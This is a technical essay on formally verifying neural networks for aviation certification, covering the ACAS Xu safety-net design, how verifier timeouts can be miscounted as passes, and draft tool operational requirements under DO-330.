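An applicant whose network has fewer inputs can aim for complete coverage. Clavière, of Collins Aerospace, presents a method for networks that approximate a function over a bounded, low-dimensional input space. The method repeatedly divides that space and uses formal verification to bound the network's error on inputs it has not seen. If the pieces cover the whole ODD, each undecided piece is a gap of known location and size, and the undecided fraction is a share of the ODD rather than of a list of test points.

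The if-then properties in the Collins benchmark could serve a similar purpose, because engineers can define them by ranges of operating conditions. Together, they could cover the ODD if the ranges left no gaps. Wider ranges would mean fewer properties, but each would be harder to prove.

For simple systems, Cofer also suggests testing the ODD at very high resolution, or rounding each input to the nearest point in the training data before it reaches the network. With rounding, the network receives only those points, so a finite number of tests could cover every input it will ever get. Rounding makes the input less precise, which may be acceptable for a few slowly changing sensors. With 216 loads, the nearest training point could be far from the actual input.

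Maintenance allows more time for verification than flight control does. On the 500-epoch Airbus network, the full sequence took about a third of a second per point on average. Maintenance engineers could therefore check each new set of loads when it arrived, instead of covering the whole domain in advance, and return to the original simulation whenever the verdict was violated or inconclusive. With the networks Airbus tested, they would have to do so for nearly half of the inputs, so the approach would need a more stable network to be worthwhile. It would also make the verifier part of the operational system. A false "verified" could then lead directly to a wrong maintenance decision, so qualifying the verifier only as a development tool would probably not be enough.

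## A collision-avoidance controller with a fallback for unproved regions

Maintenance engineers can wait for a verdict and return to the old simulation if none comes. A collision-avoidance system has to issue an advisory every second, so it has no time to run a verifier in flight. But engineers can run the verifier before the aircraft flies and have the system use something other than the network wherever the proof failed.

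Damour, De Grancey and colleagues applied this idea to ACAS Xu in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021). Neural networks replace the system's lookup tables, which take up 4 gigabytes in the version they consider. A small extract of the tables, called the safety net, stays on board for regions where the networks might give different advice from the tables.

The tables serve as the specification. Authorities already recognise them as part of the ACAS Xu standard, so the engineers only have to show that the new system gives the same advice. Damour and colleagues consider this a better basis for certification than the ten properties that Katz and colleagues checked, which have no explicit link to the standard.

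### What the engineers prove for each box

The tables list a cost for each advisory at each point on a grid of input values. The grid lines divide the input space into boxes, each covering the range between two neighbouring values of every input. For aircraft that have already lost vertical separation, there are about 36.8 million boxes.

Damour and colleagues verified a much smaller slice. They fixed the drone's speed at 438 feet per second and the other aircraft's at 414. This left three inputs (the distance and two angles) and 304,000 boxes.

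Each of these boxes has eight corners, and the table gives an advisory at every corner. Let A be the set of advisories found at the corners of box B. The property is

for all x in B, the advisory with the lowest score in N(x) is in A.

If the table gives "strong left" at all eight corners, the network must give "strong left" everywhere in the box. If six corners give "strong left" and two give "weak left", the network may give either at any point inside. In about 87 per cent of the boxes all the corners agree, so a proof there establishes that the network matches the table exactly. In the other 13 per cent, a proof only establishes that the network picks an advisory from a nearby grid point. Damour and colleagues write that their system's outputs will be exactly the same as the tables', which is more than this property guarantees.

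The engineers first ran DeepPoly, a bound propagation tool, on every box. It took about 15 minutes for each network design, or 3 milliseconds per box, and returned either "verified" or "unknown". They passed the unknown boxes, without splitting them, to Reluplex and Planet, two complete solvers, which are more exact but took between 48 and 63 hours.

DeepPoly decided most of the boxes in which the costs of the advisories are far apart. It mostly left boxes undecided where ACAS Xu orders an avoidance manoeuvre and the costs are close together, so the undecided fraction was highest in the encounters that matter most. Later verifiers decide every ACAS Xu instance in the competition within two minutes, so what took 48 hours would probably take less time today.

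### How many boxes failed, and how much memory they need

Any box without a proof goes into the safety net, whether a solver found a counterexample or ran out of time. Each box takes 24 bytes, for two corners with three 4-byte coordinates each. Damour and colleagues report a safety net of 974 kilobytes for the original Reluplex networks, which holds about 40,600 boxes, or 13 per cent of the total. They also trained two new designs to match the tables as closely as possible. The safety nets for these designs needed 4.1 and 4.0 kilobytes, or about 170 boxes each, so the verifiers proved the property for more than 99.9 per cent of the boxes.

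*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), a later account of the same work, gives the safety nets as 162 and 39 kilobytes, which at 24 bytes per box would be 2.2 and 0.5 per cent of the boxes. It also reports that the new networks agree with the tables at only about 95 per cent of the grid points. A wrong advisory at a grid point usually breaks the property in at least one of the boxes that share the point, so 95 per cent agreement is hard to reconcile with a failure rate of 0.06 per cent. One possible explanation is that Damour and colleagues measured agreement over all speeds but verified the boxes at only one pair of speeds. If so, the safety net for the remaining speeds would be proportionally larger.

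The total memory saved is also uncertain. Christensen and colleagues put the networks at 122 megabytes for the design with 50 neurons per layer and 218 megabytes for the other, so the whole system would be about 33 or 18 times smaller than the tables, respectively. But a network with six hidden layers of 50 neurons has 13,305 parameters, which take up 53 kilobytes, so 45 such networks need only 2.4 megabytes. The saving may therefore be much greater. The safety net for this slice is smaller than the networks under either estimate of their size.

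### What an undecided box costs

In flight, a check module finds the box that contains the current encounter. If the box is on the stored list, the safety net gives the advisory from the table. Otherwise, the network gives the advisory. The verifier runs before flight and is not on board.

A timeout therefore takes little storage. Each undecided box adds 24 bytes to the list, plus a few more for the advisories at its corners. If DeepPoly had failed on all 304,000 boxes, the list would have needed 7.3 megabytes. The full set has 36.8 million boxes, which have five inputs and need 40 bytes each, so if 1 per cent were undecided, the list would need about 15 megabytes. An applicant can weigh that storage against running the solvers for another month.

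An undecided region would have left a gap in the evidence in the Airbus and Collins cases, but not here, because the system never relies on the network in that region. A fallback less capable than the original table would reduce availability instead of using more memory. For example, a simple rule that always turned the drone away from nearby traffic might be safe but would interrupt many flights unnecessarily.

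This argument depends on the list of unproved boxes being correct. The check module treats every box not on the list as proved, so if a script drops the timeouts when it compiles the list, the network takes over in those boxes without warning. Engineers can guard against this by checking that the proved and stored boxes add up to 304,000. They could also list the proved boxes instead and use the table everywhere else, but then the whole table would have to stay on board.

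A false "verified" has the same effect as a missing entry. In this design the verifier's verdicts determine part of the aircraft's software, so a fault in the verifier can introduce an error into that software. DO-178C requires stricter qualification for tools whose output becomes part of the airborne software than for tools that only look for errors. Whether a list of boxes counts as such output is open to argument, but an applicant should expect an authority to raise the question.

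The biggest gap in the published evidence is the unverified speeds, not the undecided boxes. Damour and colleagues justify the fixed speeds by saying they are the worst case "most of the time", because the decisions are similar when aircraft fly more slowly. That is a reason to start with these speeds, but it doesn't prove anything about the others. The grid has 121 combinations of speed intervals, and encounters in any of them have no verdict except at exactly the chosen speeds. Verifying all the combinations on the same hardware would take eight to ten months at the same rate per box, and boxes with two more inputs are harder to verify. The boxes are independent, so engineers could spread the work over many computers.

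The safety net is a table lookup, which Damour and colleagues propose to develop under the usual software standards. They point out that avionics designers regularly use an approved fallback to reduce risk. A follow-up paper, *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (2022), sets out the certification argument in more detail, but it argues for conformity with an industry standard that was still being written.

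### The 2026 study of two simpler systems

*Towards Certifiable AI in Aviation* (Christensen, Zaeske and colleagues, 2024), from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), proposed replacing the boxes with only the single points at which a network gives the wrong answer. The 2026 study measured how much memory it takes to store these points for HCAS and VCAS, two open-source systems modelled on early ACAS X prototypes. HCAS issues five horizontal advisories, and VCAS issues nine vertical ones, such as "do not climb".

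Christensen and colleagues ran each network on every grid point and stored a list of the points where its advisory differed from the table's. Running a network on a single point always produces an answer, so this method has no inconclusive verdicts. Unlike a proof for a box, which covers everything inside it, this method covers only the grid points, so the finished system rounds each encounter to the nearest grid point before it consults the list or the network. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) had already proposed this kind of rounding for the ACAS Xu networks.

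HCAS has a grid line for every 9 degrees of bearing, so rounding to the nearest one may misplace an aircraft by up to 4.5 degrees, or nearly 400 feet sideways at a distance of 5,000 feet. The original tables interpolate between grid points, according to the study, so the new system can differ from them there even though it matches them at every grid point.

The last row of the table below, calculated for comparison, gives the memory needed to store the correct advisory for every grid point without a network, at one byte per point.

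| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points | 2,151,680 | 36,481,185 |
| Points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the fallback | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| One byte for every grid point | 2.05 MiB | 34.79 MiB |

Both systems fit into the 512 megabytes of a current flight management computer. Christensen and colleagues describe the HCAS result as a reduction of almost three orders of magnitude, but they compare it with the 4 GiB that the much larger ACAS X needs. With their safety nets included, both systems take more memory than a plain list of the same advisories. Much of the excess comes from the safety nets' storage format, which uses about 280 bytes per point for VCAS where 17 would do. The researchers estimate that a compact format would reduce VCAS to about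 20 MiB, which is smaller than the plain list. HCAS would still be larger than its plain list, because its networks alone need 3.22 MiB.

The VCAS average probably hides large differences between networks. In the study's training experiments, the typical VCAS network left a much smaller share of points to the fallback than the typical HCAS network, yet the final VCAS system left more. A few poor networks could account for this. If one VCAS network were wrong on 20 per cent of its points and the other eight made no mistakes, the average would still be as high as the one reported.

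The approach worked at every size tested, and the researchers estimate how large the real systems would be. HCAS fixes both speeds at 200 feet per second. Allowing the full range of speeds and distances would raise the number of grid points per network from about 54,000 to 1.2 billion. If the networks still got 99.65 per cent of them right, each would leave 4.2 million points to the fallback. Even in a compact format of 21 bytes per point, 40 networks would need about 3.5 gigabytes, far more memory than the flight computer has. This is only a rough guide because the error rate at that scale is unknown, and the researchers warn against treating their figures as a size estimate for a certified ACAS X.

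They argue that the choice of network affects only the resources a safety net needs, not whether it meets EASA's objectives, since the fallback corrects every error. Taken literally, this means that even a network that was wrong everywhere would qualify, with the entire table as its fallback. The table provides the safety, so the network is worth using only if it saves memory.

### Compressing the tables without a network

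An exact compression method may save more space. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) converted five ACAS Xu tables of 944 megabytes each into diagrams of 1.8 to 2.8 megabytes. A binary decision diagram is a graph of yes-or-no questions about the bits of the input, in which identical parts are stored only once. Large regions of the tables have the same advisory, so many parts of the graph are identical. The researchers checked the resulting code against every table entry and found no differences.

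This method leaves nothing undecided because there is no network property to prove. However, the diagrams store only the best advisory, not the costs. ACAS Xu combines the costs for each aircraft when several are nearby, so the diagrams work only with a single intruder. The box proofs have a similar weakness, since they show that the network ranks the right advisory first for one intruder but not that its scores are accurate enough to combine.

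The same paper shows why a network needs a fallback. The researchers tested five of the original ACAS Xu networks at the grid points. The networks matched the table 92 to 99 per cent of the time where its advisory was "clear of conflict", but only 57 to 70 per cent of the time where it was a turn.

### Where a fallback is not enough

This kind of fallback requires a reference that engineers already trust. In the presentation *DEEL AI Certification workgroup*, Pagetti (2022), one of the designers of the hybrid system, calls ACAS Xu the "simplest situation" because the network imitates a table that is treated as correct. Nobody has such a table for recognising a runway in a photograph. If a complete and practical reference did exist, engineers would have less reason to use a network.

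Even the ACAS Xu tables may not be fully reliable. Boniol and colleagues tested the ten Reluplex properties on them and found violations of four, including φ7, which forbids strong turns when there is plenty of time left. φ7 failed in the tables for a previous advisory of "weak left" or "weak right". The researchers applied the properties more widely than Katz and colleagues had, so some of the violations may be sensible advice that the properties wrongly forbid. A system that matches the tables exactly will reproduce any mistakes in them.

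Conversely, a network can sometimes outperform the table because its output varies smoothly, as Katz and colleagues mention. Under the hybrid design, such an improvement would count as a disagreement and fail the test, so the system would return to the table's advice.

The number of inputs also has to be small, for the same reason that Airbus could not cover every combination of its 216 loads. Three more inputs with 12 grid values each would turn 36.8 million boxes into about 49 billion. A system with many inputs could still have a fallback, but engineers would need another way to describe when to use it.

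Switching between the network and the table can make the drone reverse its turn during an encounter, even when both give acceptable advice. Suppose the table gives a left turn at some corners of a box and a right turn at others, and the network's output is a right turn. A second later, the drone enters a stored box and the safety net switches the advisory to a left turn. Each advisory satisfies the property for its own box, but the original tables might never have caused the reversal.

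The hybrid design reduces this risk because both the network and the table take the previous advisory into account. But each box proof covers only one decision, and a collision depends on a series of decisions. Damour and colleagues therefore built a simulator to compare the hybrid system with the original tables during complete encounters. They also planned a reachability analysis, which calculates every position the aircraft could reach under the system's advice.

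## Writing inconclusive verdicts into tool operational requirements

The hybrid collision-avoidance system relies on a complete list of unproved boxes, including those on which the verifier crashed or timed out. A sound verifier can still leave boxes off this list, because soundness only guarantees that the proofs it reports are correct. The tool operational requirements (TOR) therefore have to cover runs that end without a proof.

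### What DO-330 asks a TOR to contain

DO-330 is not free to read, but several open documents describe it. Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, note that section 10 of the standard gives the "typical and minimum content" of qualification documents. Pothon places the contents of the TOR in section 10.3.1. In outline there are seven items, which the second column applies to a neural network verifier:

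| Item | For a neural network verifier |
|---|---|
| Context of use | The objective that the proofs serve, and the test or review they replace |
| Environment | Operating system, processor, GPU, memory and solver libraries |
| Inputs | File formats for networks and properties, and the layer types allowed |
| Outputs | Verdicts, counterexamples, bounds and logs |
| Functions relied on | For example, proofs for ReLU networks but not the tool's plots |
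| Abnormal conditions | Damaged files, unsupported layers, a full disk |
| Performance | Limits on time and memory |

The open descriptions support the first five items better than the last two. LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications*, a briefing from a test-tool vendor, explains that the TOR need enough detail to show that the tool's functions and output correspond to the activity it replaces. Pothon discusses abnormal conditions mainly under the Tool Requirements, a more detailed document that the developer writes.

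At TQL-5, the least strict qualification level, an applicant who classes a timeout as abnormal might never test what the tool does after one. According to Pothon, the committee behind DO-330 wanted TQL-5 to be no more demanding than the older rule for verification tools, which required only that a tool comply with its tool operational requirements (TOR) "under normal operational conditions". Tests of abnormal conditions are based on the Tool Requirements, which come from the developer, and TQL-5 requires no developer data. Timeouts are a normal result for a verifier, so the TOR should describe them among the tool's ordinary functions. Crashes probably belong there too if the applicant plans thousands of runs.

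The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Clarification of Objective 4 from DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-0* (2020) quotes an objective that the tool operational requirements be "complete, accurate, verifiable, and consistent". The matching activity in DO-330 omits "verifiable", but the forum concludes that applicants should check it anyway. The forum is an industry user group, and its papers are not official guidance. A requirement that the tool "handle timeouts appropriately" would not be verifiable, because no test could show that the tool had violated it.

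For a commercial tool, the developer can write a first version, the developer-TOR, which the user then extends. RTCA (2020) explains that the final TOR may appear long after the tool and serve only for validation. The user's additions include representative use cases, on which the user later runs the tool. For a verifier, these should include instances it cannot decide. A research verifier probably has no developer-TOR, so the user would have to write everything. DO-330 also requires an analysis, at every level, of how the tool's known problems affect the TOR. For an open-source verifier, the public bug reports are a good starting point.

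### How a script can turn a timeout into a pass

Engineers rarely read thousands of verdicts one by one. They write a script, perhaps like this:

```
passed = 0
for instance in instances:
    output = run_verifier(instance, limit=600)
    if "counterexample" not in output:
        passed = passed + 1
print(passed, "of", len(instances), "passed")
```

The script counts an instance as a pass if the verifier found no counterexample. Test scripts often work this way, and for a test it is reasonable, since a test that ran without a failure did give the right output. Here is what happens with five instances:

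| What happened | Output | Script's count |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier finished a proof | verified | pass |
| It found an input that breaks the property | violated, with a counterexample | fail |
| Its bounds were too loose | unknown | pass |
| The operating system killed it for using too much memory | none | pass |
| It could not read one of the layers | unsupported layer | pass |

The script prints "4 of 5 passed", although the verifier proved only one property.

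The error grows as the instances get harder. In *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025) ran α,β-CROWN on 500 instances of the Marabou benchmark with a ten-minute limit for each, and the verifier solved 193. The script would count the other 307 as passes. A shorter time limit would improve the score further, and with a limit of zero seconds, or an expired solver licence that stopped every run immediately, all 500 instances would pass.

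The remedy is to count a pass only when the output includes an explicit record that the verifier finished a proof. This helps only if the TOR also apply to the script that compiles the report. If nobody checks the script's totals, an error in the script can hide a missing proof just as an error in the verifier can, so there is a good case for qualifying both. It is probably simplest to define "the tool" as the verifier, the program that launches it and the script, as the draft requirements below do.

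### The verdicts that current tools return

The words that a script has to look for differ from one verifier to the next. Lemesle and colleagues list four possible outputs for PyRAT. The table compares them with the usual labels of α,β-CROWN and of `verifyNetworkRobustness`, a function in the MATLAB programming environment:

| Result | PyRAT | α,β-CROWN | `verifyNetworkRobustness` |
|---|---|---|---|
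| Proof | True | safe or unsat | verified |
| Counterexample | False | unsafe or sat | violated |
| Neither | Unknown or Timeout | unknown or timeout | unproven |

Labels can change between versions, so engineers need to confirm them on the version they have installed.

Two of these vocabularies can easily lead to miscounted results. A script that searches α,β-CROWN's output for "safe" will also find it inside "unsafe" and count violations as proofs. The competition's property files describe the counterexample, so "sat", short for "satisfiable", means that one exists, although it sounds like a favorable result. An engineer who adapted a PyRAT script by replacing "True" with "sat" would record every proof and violation as its opposite.

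MATLAB's "unproven" verdict does not show whether the method finished or ran out of time. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* shows how to run α,β-CROWN through the function that returns this verdict. An engineer who does this should test what the function returns after a timeout. If it returns "unproven", the tool has to recover the reason from a log.

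PyRAT's list has no entry for a crash or for running out of memory. Adding one would only partly help, because a process killed by the operating system cannot write anything.

### Ten draft requirements

The following requirements are illustrative. No published standard appears to set such requirements for neural network verifiers, and the closest example is the documents from NASA's simulated qualification of the model checker Kind 2. Several tests use the two-neuron network from the worked example, f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 0.5) with x between −1 and 1, because its true maximum is exactly 0.

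*R1. For each instance, the tool shall report exactly one of these verdicts: verified, violated, unknown, timeout, stopped early, out of memory or error.*

With a closed list of verdicts, the report script can reject any other word, such as a new label in an updated verifier, instead of treating it as one of the known verdicts. The TOR also need a rule for properties with several parts. Property φ6 of ACAS Xu covers two separate boxes of inputs, so MathWorks' example passes two sets of bounds to the verifier. The property is verified only if both parts are verified, and violated if either part is violated. Otherwise it is undecided, and the record should keep the verdict for each part.

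A tester can check R1 by making the tool produce every verdict at least once. The two-neuron network can be used to produce three of them. The property f ≤ 0.1 should give "unknown" with CROWN alone and "verified" with splitting, and f ≤ −0.1 should give "violated". The tester then feeds an eighth word to the report script, and the script must record an error.

*R2. The tool shall report "verified" only after it has proved the property for every part of the input region.*

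When PyRAT splits an input region, it keeps a list of undecided boxes and continues until the list is empty. Its published algorithm removes a box from the list before analysing it. In a careless implementation, a crash during the analysis could lose the box, and the list could still end up empty. Rounding can also hide unfinished work. If one subproblem out of 208,000 is still open, a progress display with one decimal place will show 100.0 per cent.

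An engineer can test this by taking an instance that needs a known number of splits and allowing one fewer. For example, the property f ≤ 0.1 needs one split, so the tool must not report "verified" when no splits are allowed. A second test is to deliberately make the analysis of a single box fail.

*R3. The tool shall report "violated" only with an input that breaks the property when the tool runs it through the network.*

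Treating "unknown" as "violated" mixes real violations with false ones. On Airbus's 500-epoch network, the points that CROWN left undecided included 23 stable ones among hundreds of violations. An engineer given a single list of "violations" could not tell which ones needed correction, and a false violation might lead someone to retrain the network unnecessarily.

The triangle relaxation's false counterexample on the two-neuron network, at x = −0.5, is a convenient test. A tool that accepted this point without running the network on it would wrongly report a violation of f ≤ 0.1.

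*R4. If a run ends without a complete record, the tool shall report "error", or "out of memory" if it can establish that cause.*

The launching program has to meet this requirement, since a verifier that has stopped running cannot. It can write "error" for every instance before the first run and replace each entry only when a complete record arrives, so that the entry remains "error" if the run fails. The launching program should not rely on the verifier's exit code, the number a program returns when it stops. By convention, 0 means that the program ended normally, which it may do after "unknown" as well as after a proof.

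The tester kills the verifier at random moments, including while it is writing its result, and repeats the test with a full disk and an expired solver licence. None of these runs may appear as verified.

*R5. Each record shall identify the exact network file, property file and run that it belongs to.*

Each result should include a hash of the network file, which is a short code computed from the file's contents. Without it, the report script may pick up a result from an earlier version of the network. The hash also shows which network the tool analysed. MathWorks' example rescales the weights of an ACAS Xu network and exports the rescaled network to a new file before running α,β-CROWN. The proof is about the new file, so someone has to show that the new network is equivalent to the original. The example also changes one of α,β-CROWN's published settings from "max" to "min", because the outputs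 of the example's networks have the opposite sign. An engineer who missed that change might prove the wrong property.

To run the test, an engineer changes one weight of the network, leaves the old results in place and disables the verifier. Every instance must then be reported as an error.

*R6. The tool shall enforce the stated limits on elapsed time, main memory and GPU memory, and record how much of each the run used.*

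A limit of "600 seconds" is ambiguous because it could mean elapsed time or processor time, which adds up the time used by all the cores. Kaulen and colleagues allowed 600 seconds of elapsed time and gave each run 28 processor cores. The same limit on processor time could have expired after about 21 seconds. Other programs on the same computer can slow the verifier down, so it may do less work within a limit on elapsed time. A limit on the number of subproblems would depend much less on the computer, but nobody could predict when the run would end. Memory needs two limits because a GPU has its own memory. In the same experiments, each run had 448 gigabytes of main memory and 80 gigabytes on the GPU.

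The tester submits an instance that the tool cannot finish and checks that the tool stops within a stated tolerance, first on an idle computer and then on a busy one.

*R7. The tool shall record its version, all its settings (including defaults and random seeds) and the hardware it used.*

MathWorks' example sets 17 options to check one property, and it uses a GPU by default if the computer has one. PyRAT chooses between two numerical libraries according to the number of inputs, and when it runs on a GPU it loses its protection against rounding errors. Two engineers could therefore run the same script on different computers and obtain proofs of different strength. The random seed also matters because the search for counterexamples often starts from random points, and MathWorks' settings use 10,000 of them.

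The best test is to have a second engineer repeat a sample of runs using only the record and check that the verdicts match. The applicant should repeat this test after replacing a computer. Pothon explains that DO-330 lets the user assess such a change without involving the developer. However, a slower processor can turn a proof into a timeout, so the sample should include instances that finished close to the time limit.

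*R8. For every instance that ends in "unknown", "timeout" or "stopped early", the tool shall report the best bound it has proved for the whole region and the subproblems that remain open.*

Verifiers already compute most of this information. Kaulen and colleagues read the current bounds, the number of branches and the depth of splitting from three verifiers while they were running. However, the share of branches proved can differ widely from the share of the region proved. If a tool cuts a region in half, proves the first half in 99 pieces and has not yet split the second, it has proved 99 of 100 branches but only half of the region. The TOR should therefore require the share of the region if the tool splits inputs. If the tool splits neurons, each open subproblem is a combination of on and off states, which does not correspond to a simple range of operating conditions.

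On the two-neuron network, α-CROWN without splitting should report a bound of 0.25, or slightly more if it stops optimising early. If a tool splits inputs, the tester can also check that the sizes of the proved and open boxes add up to the size of the original region, and resubmit one of the open boxes as a new instance.

*R9. The report shall contain every instance on the approved list once, and its totals for each verdict shall add up to the number on that list.*

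The list of expected instances has to come from the project's requirements, not from the folder of results. If the script counts result files to get the expected total, a missing file lowers that total too, and the loss goes unnoticed. Comparing totals is not enough either, because deleting one result and duplicating another leaves the total unchanged. A tester can make both changes to check the report, which must identify both instances.

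### Predicted timeouts

Unsolved instances can take up most of the computing time in a set of runs. In the Marabou runs, the 307 unsolved instances took ten minutes each, or about 51.2 of the 51.7 GPU hours in total. Kaulen and colleagues therefore tried to predict timeouts and stop those runs early.

Their method checks each run every ten seconds. It uses measurements from the start of the run, such as the first bound and the number of unstable neurons, and signs of progress, such as the current bound and the number of branches proved. A random forest, which combines the predictions of 200 decision trees, then predicts whether the verifier will time out. If its confidence in a timeout is above 99 per cent, the method ends the run and returns "unknown".

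The researchers simulated this on recorded runs of three verifiers, with up to eleven benchmarks for each. It reduced running time by 64 per cent on average. Among the runs that lasted beyond the first check, it caught 84 per cent of the timeouts and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the instances that the verifier went on to solve. Instances solved before the first check were not at risk, so the overall loss was small. The published counts add up to 41 lost answers out of 13,348, or 0.3 per cent.

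The losses were uneven. The verifier VeriNet lost 8 of its 176 answers on the Marabou benchmark, where the method wrongly flagged about half of the solvable instances still running at the first check. The savings also exclude training. The random forests learn from runs that went to the full time limit, so engineers with a new network would first have to complete many such runs.

Stopping early cannot produce a false "verified", so it is no threat to soundness. The trouble is the label. "Unknown" would suggest that more time could not help, but for the 41 lost answers, the original ten minutes would have been enough. "Timeout" would be wrong too, because it implies that the verifier used its full ten minutes when it may have used only twenty seconds. A prediction therefore needs its own verdict:

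*R10. If the tool ends a run because it predicts a timeout, it shall report "stopped early", with the time used, the confidence of the prediction and the version of the predictor.*

To test this, an engineer lowers the predictor's confidence threshold until the tool abandons an instance it can solve. The report must show "stopped early", and a second run without the predictor must give a definitive verdict.

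With a separate verdict for early stopping, engineers can use the fast method while still changing the network, and later rerun only the instances it stopped early. On Marabou, α,β-CROWN with early stopping would have taken about 2.5 hours instead of 51.7 and missed one answer out of 193. If "unknown" also covered instances stopped early, engineers would have to rerun every undecided instance or risk leaving out some that the verifier could solve.

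### Should the TOR set a minimum decision rate?

A program that prints "unknown" for every instance could comply with all ten requirements. It would never report a false proof, it would account for every instance, and it could satisfy R8 with an infinite bound, which is valid but useless. It would fail the test for R1, which requires at least one proof, but a tool that could prove properties only of two-neuron networks would pass.

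There is a good argument for requiring the tool to decide some minimum share of its instances, and DO-330 offers some support for it. The Forum for Aeronautical Software explains in its paper on validation that the tool operational requirements (TOR) should show that they cover the process the tool is to eliminate, reduce or automate. A tool that decides no instances cannot replace any tests, so TOR that would accept such a tool arguably do not show that coverage.

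The decision rate depends on the network and the properties being checked as much as on the tool. With the same hardware and time limit, α,β-CROWN solved 979 of 980 instances on a small convolutional network and 193 of 500 on Marabou. With a required minimum of 90 per cent, the tool would pass on one network and fail on the other. Retraining the network could therefore put an unchanged tool in breach of its TOR. The applicant could not verify the requirement in advance, because the final network may not exist when qualification begins. A minimum rate would also pressure engineers to choose smaller regions or easier properties.

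The choice of verifier still affects how many instances are solved. On 960 instances for one MNIST network, α,β-CROWN solved 90 per cent, VeriNet 60 per cent and Oval 45 per cent. An applicant therefore needs a way to exclude verifiers that are too weak for the task.

A fixed set of reference instances would do this better than a percentage. The TOR would list the instances and their known answers, and require the tool to decide every one within a stated time on stated hardware. This requirement is verifiable, does not change when someone retrains the network, and fits the representative use cases that RTCA describes. The competition's ACAS Xu instances are an obvious starting point, but current tools may be unusually well tuned to them, so the set should also include instances from an early version of the applicant's own network. Ideally, the set would contain only instances that the tool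 decides in less than half the time limit, so that a busy computer does not cause a failure. Running the same set after an update would also reveal a drop in performance, like the one in ESBMC's 2026 version.

The project's verification plan should then state the minimum rate for the real network and what the engineers will do about instances that remain undecided. If a retrained network falls below that rate, the applicant has to revise the plan or the network, but does not have to requalify the verifier.

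## How the undecided fraction changes the credit an applicant can claim

Any instances still undecided after all the planned runs limit what the applicant can claim. A claim that a property holds throughout a region remains unproved if any part of the region is undecided. The applicant can still make a claim about how often a network is stable when some points are undecided, provided that it counts those points correctly.

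### What the current texts cover

In the second issue of its concept paper, EASA asks applicants to verify the stability of the trained network over its whole ODD (objective LM-12) and later to confirm that this coverage is complete (LM-16). It does not ask for a proof. For LM-12, it suggests a set of verification cases that includes normal conditions, edge cases and corner cases. It calls formal methods promising for a related objective, robustness in adverse conditions (LM-13), but says they seem limited to local evaluations.

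None of the objectives for training, verifying and implementing a network covers what to do when a verifier stops without an answer. The closest is a line under LM-16 that requires applicants to justify discrepancies in their verification results. A missing proof is arguably such a discrepancy, as under DO-333.

An undecided result could lose an applicant the most credit under another objective, IMP-06. After training, engineers convert the network into a form that runs on the aircraft, and they must show that the conversion has not harmed its properties. EASA expects this to require specific verification methods, such as formal methods. If a verifier cannot establish that the converted network is close enough to the original, none of the proofs about the original apply to the one on the aircraft. Engineers can avoid this by repeating the proofs on the converted network.

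EASA (2026) has since released a proposed third issue, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and more autonomous systems. The comment period ended on 12 August 2026. Until EASA finalises the text, an applicant can treat it only as a sign of what the guidance may become.

EASA also commissioned a two-year research project, MLEAP, from Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. The final report, EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), evaluates methods for assessing data, generalisation and robustness, with ACAS Xu as one of three test cases. According to its disclaimer, the report expresses the contractors' opinion and does not commit EASA. An applicant can therefore cite it to support a method, but not as evidence that EASA accepts the method.

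The main industry standard, ED-324 (ARP6983 in the United States), is late. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) moved this to the third quarter, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the document as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. EASA's first proposed AI rules, which refer to the draft, are not final either. EASA had yet to respond to public comments on them in September 2026, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

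Outside aviation, the standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 explains how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. A newer ISO/IEC draft, DTS 42119-3, describes analysis, including formal methods, as a complement to testing, not a replacement. An aviation applicant would need the authority's agreement before relying on either document.

Authorities can make such agreements for individual projects. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) describes how Collins and the US Federal Aviation Administration agreed on a means of compliance for a small network that recommends cruising altitudes. They recorded it in an issue paper, the American procedure for new certification questions. EASA has a similar procedure, the Certification Review Item. Either would be a sensible place to agree on how to treat undecided instances, ideally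 before anyone knows how many there are.

### A property over a whole region

Suppose engineers want to prove that every input in a region X produces a permitted output. They divide X into 1,000 boxes, and the verifier proves the property for 999 of them. Because the property for X requires all 1,000 proofs, the applicant has proved only a different property, which covers X without the last box.

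An applicant can claim credit for that second property if the record defines the missing box exactly and other evidence covers it. If the original property is false anywhere in X, it is false in the undecided box, because the proofs rule out violations everywhere else. The 999 proofs are therefore no reason to expect the last box to be safe, and "99.9 per cent proved" does not mean that the original property is 99.9 per cent likely to be true.

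The undecided share limits how much of the region could violate the property. If all the boxes are the same size, violations can occupy at most 0.1 per cent of X. Whether this is reassuring depends on what happens in that 0.1 per cent and how often aircraft enter it.

### A robustness rate over sampled points

Airbus's stress networks called for a different kind of claim, because the proofs covered small regions around test points rather than the whole domain. In a similar case with 1,000 points, a verifier might prove 940 stable, find violations at 20 and leave 40 undecided. The verdicts alone would then show only that the stability rate is between 94.0 per cent, if none of the undecided points is stable, and 98.0 per cent, if all of them are.

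The verifier fails on points where the margin is small or the bounds are loose, so the 40 undecided points are not a random sample. An applicant who drops them and reports 940 out of 960, or 97.9 per cent, assumes that they violate the property at the same rate as the other 960, which would mean fewer than one violation among the 40. That assumption would be reasonable if the verifier failed on points at random.

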